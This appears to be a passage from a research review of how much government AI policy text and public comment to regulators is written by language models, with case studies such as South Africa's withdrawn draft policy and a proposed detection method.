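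*Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026), a pilot, is the study closest to AI policy. They ran Pangram's commercial detector on 3,068 documents from ten American and Chinese sources, comparing a 2021 baseline with 2024 to April 2026. They measured the fraction of each document's text that Pangram labeled as AI-generated, averaged across documents. This average was near zero for every source in 2021. By 2026 it was 5% for the American sources and 7% for the Chinese ones, and it had risen significantly in four of the ten sources.

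| Source | What it publishes | Average AI fraction, 2026 | Documents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China | rules for the internet and generative AI | 13% | 100 |
| Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology | briefings on its work | 11% | 42 |
| *Military Review* | essays on US Army doctrine | 10% | 35 |
| DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency | news about its research | 8% | 13 |
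| Federal Register | US agency documents that mention AI | no signal | 86 |
| OSTP | White House science news | no signal | 5 |

In the United States, the flagged text was in essays and publicity, with none in the documents closest to policymaking. In China, the regulator that writes many of the rules for generative AI had the highest score of all. These results are weak evidence for a conclusion about the two governments because independent tests of Pangram on Chinese text are scarce, the documents are of different kinds, and Pangram helped to fund the study. Five White House releases are too few to support a conclusion. The 86 Federal Register documents are better evidence. They make it unlikely that models wrote a large part of US agencies' published AI notices, though a sample of that size could easily miss a share of a few per cent.

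### South Africa's draft AI policy

The best-known case of machine-written material in a government's AI policy was discovered through the policy's bibliography, without a classifier. South Africa's communications department started work on a national AI policy in 2024. The cabinet approved a draft on 25 March 2026, and the department published it on 10 April, with public comments due by 10 June, according to *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), a report by SAnews, the government's news agency.

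The draft would have created a National AI Commission, an ethics board, a regulatory authority and an ombudsperson, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa’s Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). An "AI insurance superfund" would have compensated people harmed by AI when liability was unclear. Organisations using AI would have had to open their systems to audit, explain the systems' decisions and let people override critical ones. DLA Piper noted that the draft left most of the detail to later regulations and did not make clear who would pay for the fund.

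Two weeks after South Africa's draft AI policy was published, reporters at the news site News24 went through its 67 references, as they describe in *Govt's draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026). Some entries were submissions to the government's own inquiry or other material that didn't claim to be academic. The reporters could not find several of the journal articles. One was attributed to the *AI Policy Journal*, which does not appear to exist. Others were attributed to real journals, so the reporters wrote to the editors. The managing editor of the *South African Journal of Philosophy* replied that the journal had never published the article, or anyone with the lead author's surname. The editors of *AI & Society* and the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* could not find the articles attributed to their journals either. News24 counted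 at least six fictitious references and said it could not establish the exact number.

The department first described the problem as "minor referencing discrepancies" that did not affect the substance of the policy. On 26 April the minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft. He said the failure had "compromised the integrity and credibility of the draft policy", and that the most plausible explanation was that AI-generated citations had been included without proper checks.

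Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* describes a parliamentary hearing on 26 May. The department had suspended two officials, who acknowledged using ChatGPT while editing the document and not telling anyone. The department's director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, traced the references to a Chilean document that officials had translated from Spanish and used as background. When the committee's chair asked whether the fake references had come from Chile, she would not confirm it and said the investigation was still going on.

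The references are unlikely to have come from Chile. Of the five fictitious articles that News24 listed, four have South Africa in the title and the fifth is about Africa. A Chilean policy paper would have had little reason to cite them. It seems more likely that somebody had a model adapt the translated text to South Africa, or asked it for local sources, and that the model made up titles to match. Anné Verhoef, who directs an AI centre at North-West University in South Africa, told News24 that language models predict which citations would make a text look credible, whether or not the works exist.

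Malatsi told the committee that the department had "a systems challenge and equally a people challenge", and conceded that it lacked the capability to lead AI policy by itself. He appointed seven unpaid experts, chaired by Benjamin Rosman of the University of the Witwatersrand, to challenge the next draft and check its evidence, but the department's staff will still write it. In June the national science academy, ASSAf (2026), called for more transparency and expert oversight.

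The formal withdrawal came after the minister's announcement. The cabinet approved it in early June (SAnews, *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy*, 2026), and the official notice appeared on 12 June (ITWeb, *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted*, 2026), two days after the original deadline for comments.

The replacement is also behind schedule, and six references have now delayed the policy by about a year. At the May hearing, officials expected to publish the new text for comment in January 2027. *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026) reported that in September Malatsi was promising to get it to the cabinet by the end of March. According to *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* (Whitehead, 2026), it will not be public before then. *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that in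 late November the officials redrafting the policy told the parliamentary committee they had no mandate to brief it on the new text, while members considered a separate AI law.

### Similar cases elsewhere

Some other governments have not withdrawn documents that contained fake or faulty references. Tech Policy Press' *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* compares South Africa with the European Union and the United States. Outside researchers found AI-generated or otherwise wrong references in threat reports from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. By one count, 26 of the 492 footnotes in one report were incorrect. ENISA issued a revised version with some of the links corrected. The White House's "Make Our Children Healthy Again" assessment, published in May 2025, cited studies that did not exist and misattributed others.

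The *Washington Post* found more direct evidence in the American report, where dozens of footnotes contained a tag that OpenAI's software attaches to the citations it generates. The tag shows that a citation passed through an OpenAI tool even when the cited study is real, which a reader couldn't learn by looking up the study.

Governments also get model-written text in reports they buy from consultants. In October 2025 the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government, after an academic noticed that the report cited papers that don't exist. A department that commissions such a report may not know that a model was involved.

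### Reference checking as a detection method

Anyone can repeat News24's check by looking up each source in a library database, on the journal's website or in the table of contents of the cited issue, and writing to the journal's editor if the source isn't there. The checker then sorts each reference into one of three classes.

| Class | What the checker finds | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Real | The work exists as cited | Nothing about who wrote the text |
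| Garbled | The work exists, but the authors, year, page numbers or link are wrong | A human slip or a model's error |
| Non-existent | No such work, and perhaps no such journal | Very probably model output that nobody checked |

The middle category causes most of the difficulty. People mistyped page numbers and copied faulty references from one another long before ChatGPT, and links go dead for many reasons, so ENISA's 26 incorrect footnotes can't all be counted as signs of AI use. Citations of non-existent works are much stronger evidence, because a person has little reason to invent a plausible title with a volume, issue and page range. A checker still has to rule out an obscure publication or a badly garbled reference to a real one, so the editors' replies were stronger evidence than a failed search. Joubert and Riedlinger, in *Integrity under pressure*, call such citations "ghost references"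 and warn that they can get past peer review because reviewers seldom look up every source.

A fictitious reference shows that somebody put a model's output into a document and nobody checked it, but it is very weak evidence of how much of the document a model wrote. DLA Piper took South Africa's fictitious references as a sign that AI tools had generated the policy. However, an official who wrote every paragraph and then asked ChatGPT for a reading list could have produced the same bibliography. The two suspended officials admitted only to using ChatGPT in editing. Six of the 67 references were fake (9%), but that figure cannot be used to estimate how much of the policy a model wrote.

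The method also misses anyone who checks their references. Suppose that 100 ministries each have a model write a report with 50 references, and that the model invents 5% of them. About 92 of the drafts will contain at least one fake. If 90 of the ministries check their references and replace the fakes, about nine of the other ten reports will still contain one. A journalist who looks up every reference in all 100 published reports will catch about nine ministries, even though a model wrote every report.

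The count also depends on the model. If a newer one searches for its sources and invents only 0.5% of them, about 22 of the 100 drafts will contain a fake, and the journalist will catch about two of the ten careless ministries. So the number of scandals could fall because models or checking improved, even if ministries used AI for just as much drafting as before. Press releases, ministers' statements and most rules cite few academic sources or none, so outsiders can measure AI use in them only with a classifier or a corpus-level estimate.

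## Public comments to United States regulators

Outsiders can study public comments more easily than ministers' statements or press releases, because anyone can download most of them from Regulations.gov. But very few people have measured how many were written by language models. The most transparent count comes from a Washington think tank, and a company that sells an AI detector reports a much higher one.

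### Two proceedings at the communications regulator

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, broadcasting and satellite companies, has its own comment website. For the Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*, Scott Wallsten and Nathaniel Lovin ran every comment in two FCC proceedings through Pangram. There were 61 comments in a proceeding on moving the telephone network to internet technology and 83 in one on satellite licensing.

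Pangram labelled 131 of the 144 comments (91%) as fully human-written. It found some AI text in the other 13 (9%), including two that it labelled fully AI-generated. It flagged 45 of 972 passages (4.6%) in the telephone proceeding and 11 of 919 (1.2%) in the satellite proceeding. Pangram rarely flags human text as AI, so the two comments it labelled fully AI-generated probably are. Even if it missed a third of the comments written or edited with a model, as in Nakajima and Mizuno's harsh test, the true number would be about 20 instead of 13.

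One of the 13 came from Embratel TVSAT, a Brazilian satellite company, whose long legal submission Pangram divided into 17 passages.

| Passages, in order | Subject | Pangram's AI score |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | cover page, summary, foreign ownership, construction milestones, surety bonds | 0–4% |
| 8 | changes to the bond terms | 26% |
| 9–11 | spacing between satellites, reporting and disposal, US contact point | 54–67% |
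| 12 | default service rules | 25% |
| 13–14 | coordination with other operators, exemptions for existing licences | 56–59% |
| 15 | reporting of satellite positions | 42% |
| 16 | five numbered proposals on that reporting | 79% |
| 17 | final considerations | 53% |

The Technology Policy Institute infers that lawyers wrote the parts that needed their knowledge of the company's position, then had a model draft the more routine arguments. That is plausible, and it would make the filing AI-assisted. But most of the high scores are between 50% and 70%, where Pangram is far from certain. The company, which is Brazilian, may instead have had a model translate or polish the later sections, or a second lawyer with a more formulaic style may have written them.

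Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the entire post about these results from Wallsten's prompts, according to a disclosure in the post's first lines. The post describes the sections on position reporting as consistently above 50%, but the chart below shows 42% for one of them.

### The Education Department's 30%

In 2025 the US Department of Education invited written comments for a public hearing on changes to student loans and Pell Grants, the federal grants for low-income students. Lambert (2026), in *30% of Public Feedback on Higher Education Act Changes (Student Financial Aid)*, reports that the detector Originality.ai classified 215 of 707 comments (30.4%) as "likely AI". Lambert is the marketing and sales director of the company that sells the detector, and recommends the detector to regulators at the end of the study.

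The company analyzed 707 of the docket's 1,124 comments, leaving out the 417 with fewer than 100 words. This was sensible because detectors are unreliable on very short texts, but it means the 30% describes only the longer comments. If people wrote all the short ones themselves, the share for the whole docket would be 19%.

The study gives neither a false positive rate nor the score at which a comment counted as "likely AI". If the detector wrongly flagged 10% of human comments and caught 95% of the AI ones, the true AI share would be about 24%. A bigger uncertainty is whether the label covers human writing that a model lightly edited. Originality.ai flagged most of the lightly polished articles in the Arabic test, and if it treats English the same way, many of the 215 commenters may have used a model only to correct their grammar.

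Lambert also claims that AI comments were concentrated on the most important policy questions, with eligibility at 83.7%. That figure is the share of the 215 AI comments that contained a keyword about eligibility, not the share of eligibility comments that were AI. It can't show concentration without the matching figure for human comments. The AI comments also averaged 250 words, compared with 185 for the human ones, so they had more room to include a keyword on any subject.

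### Why the two counts differ

The best comparison for Originality.ai's 30% is the 9% of FCC comments that had any AI signal, because Originality.ai's label may include partial use. Detector errors alone would explain the remaining gap only if Originality.ai flagged about a quarter of purely human comments. That rate seems too high for a commercial detector on unedited English, though not for one that also flags polished text.

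The commenters also differed. Companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations sent most of the FCC comments, and many of them employ lawyers who regularly write such filings. A student or college employee commenting on loan rules usually has no lawyer, so a chatbot offers them more help. Similarly, guest writers in newspapers used AI far more than staff columnists.

A comment's length also affects how much of it a model is likely to write. The FCC comments averaged about 13 passages each, so a commenter could use a model for one section and write the rest. A 200-word comment is roughly one passage, and a person who uses a model for it is likely to have it write or rework the whole text.

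Nobody appears to have run both detectors on both sets of comments, which would separate the effect of the detector from that of the commenters. This would be easy to do, since both sets are public. Until someone does, a reasonable reading is that AI writing was uncommon in specialist filings in these two proceedings and considerably more common in comments from individuals, though nobody has measured the rate among individuals well.

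### Cases without a usable share

Officials at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, are sure that commenters used AI but can't say how many. The agency's August 2023 proposed rule on reporting cryptocurrency transactions has 44,821 posted comments. *Tax Regulations* (2026), from Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that IRS officials said AI had increased the number of comments and the work of reading them. GAO confirmed that some commenters reported using AI, and found others complaining that AI submissions had "spammed" the agency.

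The IRS has no means of identifying AI-written comments. Its software for finding duplicates helped with comments on the cryptocurrency rule, but officials noted that AI writes a different comment for each person even when the comments all make the same point. Staff must consider every unique comment, whether a person or AI wrote it. Officials said the volume of comments did not substantially delay the rule, because they had enough staff at the time.

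In October 2023 the British health department consulted the public on smoking and vaping, and it later judged that bots had sent 90,835 of the 118,756 responses, or 76%. This is the most striking figure from outside the United States, but it has little to do with AI writing. Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath published it in October 2026. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) calls the responses bot-generated, and the *Guardian* called the senders AI bots. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) says the two researchers could not verify the department's classification or find out who was responsible.

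None of the flagged responses contained written text. All but two answered only three multiple-choice questions, and more than 99.9% of those responses opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. A simple script can tick three boxes, so the case is evidence of automated voting but doesn't show how many people use language models to write. The department excluded the flagged responses, and the ban went ahead.

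Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg article from June on the large numbers of comments about energy projects and environmental rules, "often generated with the help of automation tools and artificial intelligence". The quoted passage doesn't give the share of comments generated this way. A well-known example of this practice is the campaign that sent more than 20,000 emails to Southern California's air-quality regulator.

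### Has AI increased the number of comments?

The number of public comments has risen enormously. Chatbots may have contributed by making commenting easier, but most of the rise came too early for them to explain it. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) counts the comments that agencies had published on Regulations.gov. Both men used to read and answer public comments as federal officials.

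| Period | Published comments a year, on average |
|---|---|
| 2000–2007 | about 46,000 |
| 2008–2015 | about 279,000 |
| 2016–2025 | 1.52 million |

The early figures are less reliable because agencies moved to the site gradually and sometimes misdated old comments, but the increase is far too large for that to matter much.

This growth came from a small but increasing number of dockets that attract huge organised responses, not from agencies opening more dockets. In a small example from the GAO report, auditors picked ten proposed tax rules at random from 2017 to early 2026. Six of them drew 16 comments or fewer. One, on religious exemptions from health insurance rules, drew 11,050, or 97.5% of the comments on all ten. Without it, the average falls from 1,133 comments per rule to 31. That rule dates from 2017, five years before ChatGPT was released.

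The yearly average grew about sixfold between the first two periods in the table and about five and a half times between the second and third. ChatGPT was available for only the last three years of the third period, so growth was just as fast before it existed. Large-scale fraud also happened before ChatGPT. The FCC, whose comments are not in these totals, received more than 20 million on net neutrality in 2017, and Marcum and Paine attribute most of them to a bot scheme.

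AI could still have added to the total since 2023, and the IRS officials believe it did on their cryptocurrency rule. But ordinary campaigns can produce similar numbers of comments. A tax rule on clean hydrogen, which the IRS proposed four months after the cryptocurrency rule, has 29,989 posted comments, and officials attribute the mass response to interest groups that gave their members templates.

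A campaign that once sent 5,000 copies of a form letter can now have a language model write 5,000 versions of it, so the same number of participants produces 5,000 distinct comments instead of one. Researchers usually find campaigns with programs that look for near-identical wording. One of these methods, MinHash, reduces each text to a short fingerprint and groups texts whose fingerprints largely match. *DOCKET* (2026), a dataset of comments on federal rules, uses MinHash, but according to its documentation, campaigns increasingly evade it with paraphrases, reordered sentences or rewrites by language models.

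The same problem affects the best study of who comments on a controversial rule. In May 2026 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed that political appointees review federal research grants before agencies award them. *The Public Rejects OMB's Federal Financial Assistance Rule* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) analysed the roughly 51,000 comments public by 9 July. About 77% came from people with no stated affiliation, and 94% opposed the rule. Only 16% were form letters, about 8,400 from 210 campaigns, so Marcum and Haddad concluded that opponents mostly wrote their own comments.

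The analysis did not use an AI detector. Scientific societies had set up websites to help their members write comments, and a tool that gives each user different wording would leave no near-identical letters to find. The 16% share of form letters is therefore a lower bound on organised comments, and some of the other 84% may also have been written with help.

### The faulty comment counter

News reports said the grants rule received about 500,000 comments. McKenzie (2026), a science policy reporter at the American Institute of Physics, reported 496,769 at the close of the comment period, of which just over 50,000 were public. The total came from Regulations.gov, where anyone could inflate it.

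A commenter who attached a file had to say whether it contained comments from more than one person and, if so, how many people it represented. The site then added that number, up to 999,999, to the docket's count of comments received. In *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* (2026), Marcum and Haddad describe testing this on 16 July 2026 on a Bureau of Land Management docket that had 310 comments. They attached a file and entered 999,999, and the next day the docket's total was more than a million. Three days earlier, their article on the grants rule had mentioned more than 200,000 comments still waiting for publication.

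The question had a legitimate purpose because organisations often submit thousands of members' comments in one file. One reader of the post, who had checked every attachment from 2005 to 2020 said to contain more than 99 comments, replied that reputable organisations did not inflate their numbers. He warned that if organisations can no longer submit in bulk, they will send their members to the site to comment individually, and officials will have more repetitive comments to process.

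The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question on 4 September. On 10 September it changed the description of the count to say that it includes unpublished submissions. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) compared comments received with comments posted and found that the agency had not corrected the old totals.

| Proposed rule or notice | Received | Posted | Likely reason for the gap |
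|---|---|---|---|
| OMB grants rule | 496,606 | 164,654 | inflated entries |
| Land management notice | 1,037,743 | 4,477 | the researchers' own test |
| Safety order for one Airbus model | 656,575 | 4 | probably inflated entries |
| Copyright Office rule on online payments | 91,510 | 0 | probably inflated entries |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule on protected waters | 121,798 | 2,095 | one letter posted for each mass campaign |

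In July the two researchers had guessed that the true number for the grants rule was close to the 50,000 comments then public. OMB later posted more than three times that many, but the reported half million was still about three times the posted total. Posted totals are also imperfect, because agencies withhold some comments, and Rutgers' *Comments on OMB research rule mysteriously removed from federal website* describes posted comments on this rule disappearing. Marcum and Haddad also checked a random sample of 300 proposed rules, and the reported and posted counts were close for most of them.

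An accurate estimate of the share of comments written by AI requires an accurate total. If a classifier found 10,000 AI-written comments on the grants rule, they would make up 2% of the comments received according to the counter, but 6% of the comments posted. A newspaper that used the counter's total without checking it would report a third of the real share.

For the waters rule, it matters far more whether the total counts posted or received comments, even if nobody cheated. The EPA posts one copy of a form letter that thousands of people sent, but it has no reason to treat thousands of differently worded AI comments as copies. If 400 of the 2,095 posted comments were AI-written, they would make up 19% of the distinct texts that staff have to read and 0.3% of all the comments received.

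## Public comments on AI policy

Governments have collected tens of thousands of comments on AI policy, but nobody appears to have published an estimate of how many were written by language models. Researchers have sorted these comments by author, topic and outlook, and have traced the sources they cite, without running a detector on them. The closest estimates of the share written by language models are for comments on other subjects. The Technology Policy Institute found 9% in two FCC proceedings, and Originality.ai reported 30% for student aid. Neither figure can be safely applied to comments on AI, which come from a different mix of people.

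### Who writes to governments about AI

The best-known file contains responses to the White House's request for ideas for its AI Action Plan. The request was open from 6 February to 15 March 2025, and the government's NITRD program published 10,068 responses on 24 April. NITRD first removed duplicates and submissions that did not answer the request, so researchers can't use the file to count how many people joined a letter-writing campaign.

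Organisations sent 755 of the responses, according to *AI in every home*, an analysis by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. Individuals sent the rest, about 92%, and nearly all of them raised the use of copyrighted work to train AI models.

Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, used Google's Gemini to sort the same file and corrected some of the results by hand. They counted 16 responses from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and venture capital firms, and 9,318 from "civil society", which included individuals, universities, charities, trade associations and companies outside technology. They discarded another 485 as unserious, off-topic or too vague, such as a one-line plea to build data centres in Utah. The commenters chose to take part, so the file is not the "representative snapshot of America's opinions on AI" that Carvão,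 Yashiro and Jeloka call it. A random sample of Americans would be unlikely to agree so widely that copyright was the issue to raise.

Britain's consultation on copyright and AI ran from December 2024 to 25 February 2025. In a parliamentary answer reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a minister said it had received 11,587 responses, and added that some emails only supplied evidence for an online response. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives 11,520, with 10,110 submitted through the online form and 1,410 by email. Most responses came from copyright owners and the creative industries, and many repeated or built on campaigners' template letters. Officials read each one. Most respondents rejected the government's preferred plan, which would have let AI developers train on copyrighted works unless the owner opted out,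 and the government no longer prefers it.

Technology workers were more prominent in Canada's consultation on AI strategy, which the ministry Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada ran in October 2025. The ministry reports that 35% of participants came from information technology or cybersecurity and 15% from the arts. More than 11,300 people took part and together answered over 64,600 questions, according to BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation*. The government used AI to help write its summary of the answers.

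The share of responses sent by individuals rather than organisations ranged from 1.4% to 74% across the three national consultations on AI that *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares, with Australia at 36%. A single figure for "comments on AI policy" would therefore depend heavily on which consultation the researcher picked.

### The evidence in the longer comments

Tran and colleagues assembled the widest American collection. They searched the Federal Register for AI-related terms and kept 40 dockets from ten agencies that were strongly related to AI and had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. The dockets held 13,698 comments. (For 146 that the agencies had not published, the researchers filed freedom-of-information requests.)

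They then removed the 10,452 comments that were under two pages long, more than three-quarters of the total. Individuals wrote 8,327 of these. The researchers don't know the type of commenter for the other 2,125, but nearly all were form letters, with a median length of 113 words. Further exclusions, including near-duplicates and files without readable text, left 2,664 comments. Businesses sent 709 of them, more than any other group.

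Those 2,664 comments contain about 26,500 citations, or ten each on average. Just over half are to websites, a fifth to research articles, another fifth to government sources and about 6% to laws and legal decisions. Tran and colleagues compared groups of commenters after adjusting for comment length.

| Commenter | Citations per comment, relative to a business |
|---|---|
| University | 2.4 times |
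| Civil society organisation | 2.3 times |
| Government body | 2.2 times |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 times |
| Business | 1 |
| Individual | 0.6 times |

Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did, while trade associations relied on legal sources. Tran and colleagues wanted to know whether AI companies flood regulators with technical material that others can't match. The companies don't do this in these comments, though they have other channels, such as lobbying and testimony to Congress. Self-citation is common among all types of commenters. Of the 779 commenters in that part of the analysis, more than half cited their own work at least once, and 38 made 55% of all self-citations.

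These citations could reveal some careless use of language models. Tran and colleagues looked up the cited research articles in bibliographic databases, and the references that matched nothing would be a good starting point for a check like the one News24 ran on South Africa's draft policy. Such a check could not measure how many commenters used a model, and it would miss most individual commenters because they cite little.

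The two-page cut-off suits a study of evidence, but it would badly distort a count of AI writing because it excludes most comments from individuals. Running a detector on the 2,664 comments would show something about lobbyists, companies and universities, but almost nothing about the thousands of artists and other members of the public who wrote a paragraph or two.

### Preparing the texts

Researchers have already tried each step of a direct measurement on other kinds of text, so it needs no new technique. The White House file is the obvious place to start. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has built a searchable database of the recommendations in the file, and Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026) have released the program they used to clean the letters for *Whose Voice Counts?*.

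Cleaning matters because comments contain a lot of text that the commenter did not write. Tran and colleagues removed agency questions that commenters had repeated, required statements that the comment may be made public, signature blocks, footnotes and reference lists. If 40 of a comment's 150 words come from the agency, a detector run on the whole comment is partly classifying the agency's prose.

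The researcher would then group near-duplicates. Tran and colleagues first matched identical texts. For the rest, they scored each pair's similarity by how many characters one would have to insert or delete to turn one text into the other, and treated pairs scoring above 0.90 as near-duplicates. Two 1,000-character letters score about 0.90 if 100 characters in one have been replaced with 100 different ones. In one pair they found, an animator and a small business owner each introduce themselves as "an everyday American" and then make the same complaint about AI companies in almost the same words.

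The percentage of AI-generated comments depends on whether identical letters are counted separately or as one text. Suppose a campaign had a model write one letter, and 2,000 people sent it to a consultation that drew 10,000 responses. If the other 8,000 people each wrote their own, 20% of the responses are AI-generated, but only one of the 8,001 distinct texts is. The first figure describes the people who took part, and the second describes the texts that officials have to read. An analysis of the British file, which contains template letters, would need to report both. The first figure can't be recovered for the White House file because NITRD removed the duplicates.

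The next step is to separate organisations from individuals. Individuals wrote nearly all the comments in the White House file, so an overall share would mostly describe them. If models wrote 40% of the organisations' comments and 10% of the individuals', the combined share would be about 12%. Yet the organisations' comments may have more influence on the outcome. Karakanta and colleagues compared the topics in the letters with those in the AI Action Plan and concluded that the plan mostly reflects the private sector's concerns.

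### Finding the error rates

Running a detector on comments from before November 2022 shows how often it wrongly flags this kind of text. Two sets of such comments on AI are available. One responds to the White House science office's 2021 request on biometric technologies, such as face recognition. The other responds to an earlier consultation on AI and intellectual property by the UK Intellectual Property Office, which received 88 written submissions and published the responses.

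A small baseline gives an uncertain estimate of a detector's false positive rate. If a detector flagged none of the 88 British submissions, its true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Estimating a rate near 2% to within one percentage point takes roughly 750 old comments, so the researcher would have to pool comments from many requests. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) shows how much estimates from small baselines can vary. Its detector flagged between 0% and 2.2% of a month's articles from before generative AI became popular.

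The old comments also have to resemble the new ones. The British submissions of that period came from industry, academia and the legal professions, whereas the White House file is mostly short letters from individuals. Imbue, an AI company that analysed comments on a US Commerce Department request about AI accountability, found that individuals wrote less formally and with less structure than organisations. A false positive rate measured on lawyers' submissions therefore may not hold for letters from individuals. Old comments of the same length from members of the public would be a better comparison for those letters, even if they were about subjects other than AI.

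To measure sensitivity, the researcher could create machine-written comments from several hundred of the old ones by having a model translate each comment, correct its grammar, expand it from notes, or write a new one from a single line. The detector's results on each batch would show which kinds of help it can detect. For the White House file, the models should be those that people were using in early 2025, since detectors that do well on one model can fail on another.

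The same batches would allow separate figures for AI-generated and AI-assisted comments. Long submissions from organisations also need to be broken down by passage, as Embratel's FCC filing was.

### Correcting the share

The correction used for opinion pieces, which accounts for both error rates, also applies here. The error rates below are illustrative because nobody has measured them on comments about AI. Each cell gives the true share of comments written by language models if a detector flags 20% of all comments.

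| | False positive rate 2% | False positive rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 85% | 22% | 19% |
| Sensitivity 60% | 31% | 27% |

A detector's error rates might be like those in the top left cell for organisations' submissions of several pages, and like those in the bottom right cell for comments of a hundred words. If it flagged 20% of each group, the true shares that used models would be about 22% and 27%, so each group needs its own correction.

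The correction also fails when the detector flags few comments. If a detector with a 5% false positive rate flags 4% of the individuals' comments, the formula gives a negative share. The researcher could then report only that the share was too small to detect with that tool.

Visokay and colleagues' study of web pages offers a model for this part of the work. They corrected a detector's raw results for false positives and false negatives, and adjusted for differences between their sample and the web as a whole. In the years before commercial language models, when there was little AI text to find, the uncorrected share of AI text was substantially higher than their estimate.

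### How many comments to check

To estimate a share near 20% to within two percentage points, with the usual 95% confidence, a researcher needs about 1,540 randomly drawn comments:

n = 1.96² × 0.20 × 0.80 / 0.02² ≈ 1,537

A small file needs a somewhat smaller sample, about 1,330 for the 10,068 White House responses. But a random sample of 1,540 from that file would include only about 115 organisations, and the margin of error on the share for organisations would be around seven points either way. It makes more sense to check all 755 organisations and sample only the individuals.

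The margin of two points applies to the flagged share before any correction for the detector's errors. Dividing by the difference between sensitivity and false positive rate widens it to about 2.4 points in the better case above (85% and 2%) and 3.6 points in the worse one (60% and 5%). Uncertainty about the error rates matters more. The four results in the table range from 19% to 31%, and running the detector on the entire file would remove the sampling error but not narrow that range. A researcher with a limited budget should therefore spend it on the old comments and the manufactured ones rather than on a larger sample.

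Running a second detector is a useful check on these measurements. The Pew Research Center ran two versions of Pangram on the same web pages, and they agreed on 96% of them. But both versions label most pages human, so they would agree on most pages by chance. Cohen's kappa, which discounts such agreement, was only 0.61, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If the two versions flagged equal shares of the pages, these numbers imply that each flagged about 5%, and that more than half of the pages flagged by either version were flagged by only one. Their totals were still close, as were those of the two detectors in the newspaper audit.

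### Following the share over time

Governments have now asked about AI often enough to supply a series of dated files.

| Request | Closed | Use in a series |
|---|---|---|
| White House science office, biometric technologies | before ChatGPT | baseline |
| UK Intellectual Property Office, AI and intellectual property | before ChatGPT | baseline, and first point on copyright |
| US Copyright Office, copyright and AI | October 2023 | early chatbot period |
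| UK government, copyright and AI | February 2025 | same subject, 16 months later |
| White House, AI Action Plan | March 2025 | largest US file with a published breakdown of its authors |
| White House, AI research and development plan | May 2025 | same office, two months later |
| Federal Trade Commission, accuracy of AI systems | July 2026 | most recent point |

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2023) opened the third of these. NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* contains the responses on the research plan, and Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) describes the most recent request.

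A trend line through these files would be misleading because the commenters change along with the date. A rise in model-written text between the Copyright Office's file and the Federal Trade Commission's might reflect wider use of chatbots or just a shift from artists to software companies. Three of the files concern copyright, so comparing only those keeps the subject roughly constant, though two are British and one is American.

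Following the same commenters over time would be better still. Many organisations write to several agencies under different names, which Tran and colleagues have already matched. If a trade association commented in 2021, 2023 and 2025, its 2021 comment can serve as the baseline for the later ones, much as newspaper reporters' old articles did for Russell and colleagues. The researcher should use the same version of the detector for every year but measure its sensitivity separately on each year's models. Otherwise, a switch to a new model whose text the detector misses would look like a decline in AI use.

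### Short comments and unusual commenters

Letters from individuals are the largest part of the file and the hardest to measure. Many are presumably not much longer than the form letters that Tran and colleagues excluded, and may contain too little text for a detector to classify reliably. Leaving out everything under 100 words, as Originality.ai did for student aid, would remove many of the commenters the measurement was meant to cover.

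A corpus-level estimate, like the one Liang and colleagues made for peer reviews, may suit these comments better than a classifier. If the roughly 9,300 individual responses to the White House average 100 words, they total about 930,000 words, which is plenty for such an estimate. The difficulty is finding suitable human-written comments for comparison. Hardly anyone was writing to governments about generative AI in 2021, so a comparison with older comments would pick up the change in subject as well as the use of language models. Counting only non-technical adjectives, as Liang and colleagues did, might reduce this problem, and a test on mixtures with known proportions of human and model-written text would show whether it is enough.

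A sensible study would run a classifier on comments from organisations and a corpus-level estimate on comments from individuals. Because the two methods count different things, it should also run both on the longer individual comments, where either method can be used.

Commenters who work on AI may use language models more than other people do. They may also use newer models that detectors recognise less often, and be better at editing out signs of machine-written text. A set of comments like Canada's, where more than a third of participants came from the technology sector, could therefore contain a high share of model-written text even if detectors flag little of it.

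Many other commenters on AI have reasons to avoid using it. Carvão and colleagues describe a group of 463 responses, with too little policy content to receive a second label, as deeply sceptical of AI and inclined to treat its training as theft. People with that view are perhaps less likely to use a chatbot to write a comment. This is a guess, and a campaign's organisers may have used a model to help with a template even if the signatories would never use one themselves. Comments on AI may also quote a chatbot's answer as an example, which a detector would flag even though the commenter wrote the rest.

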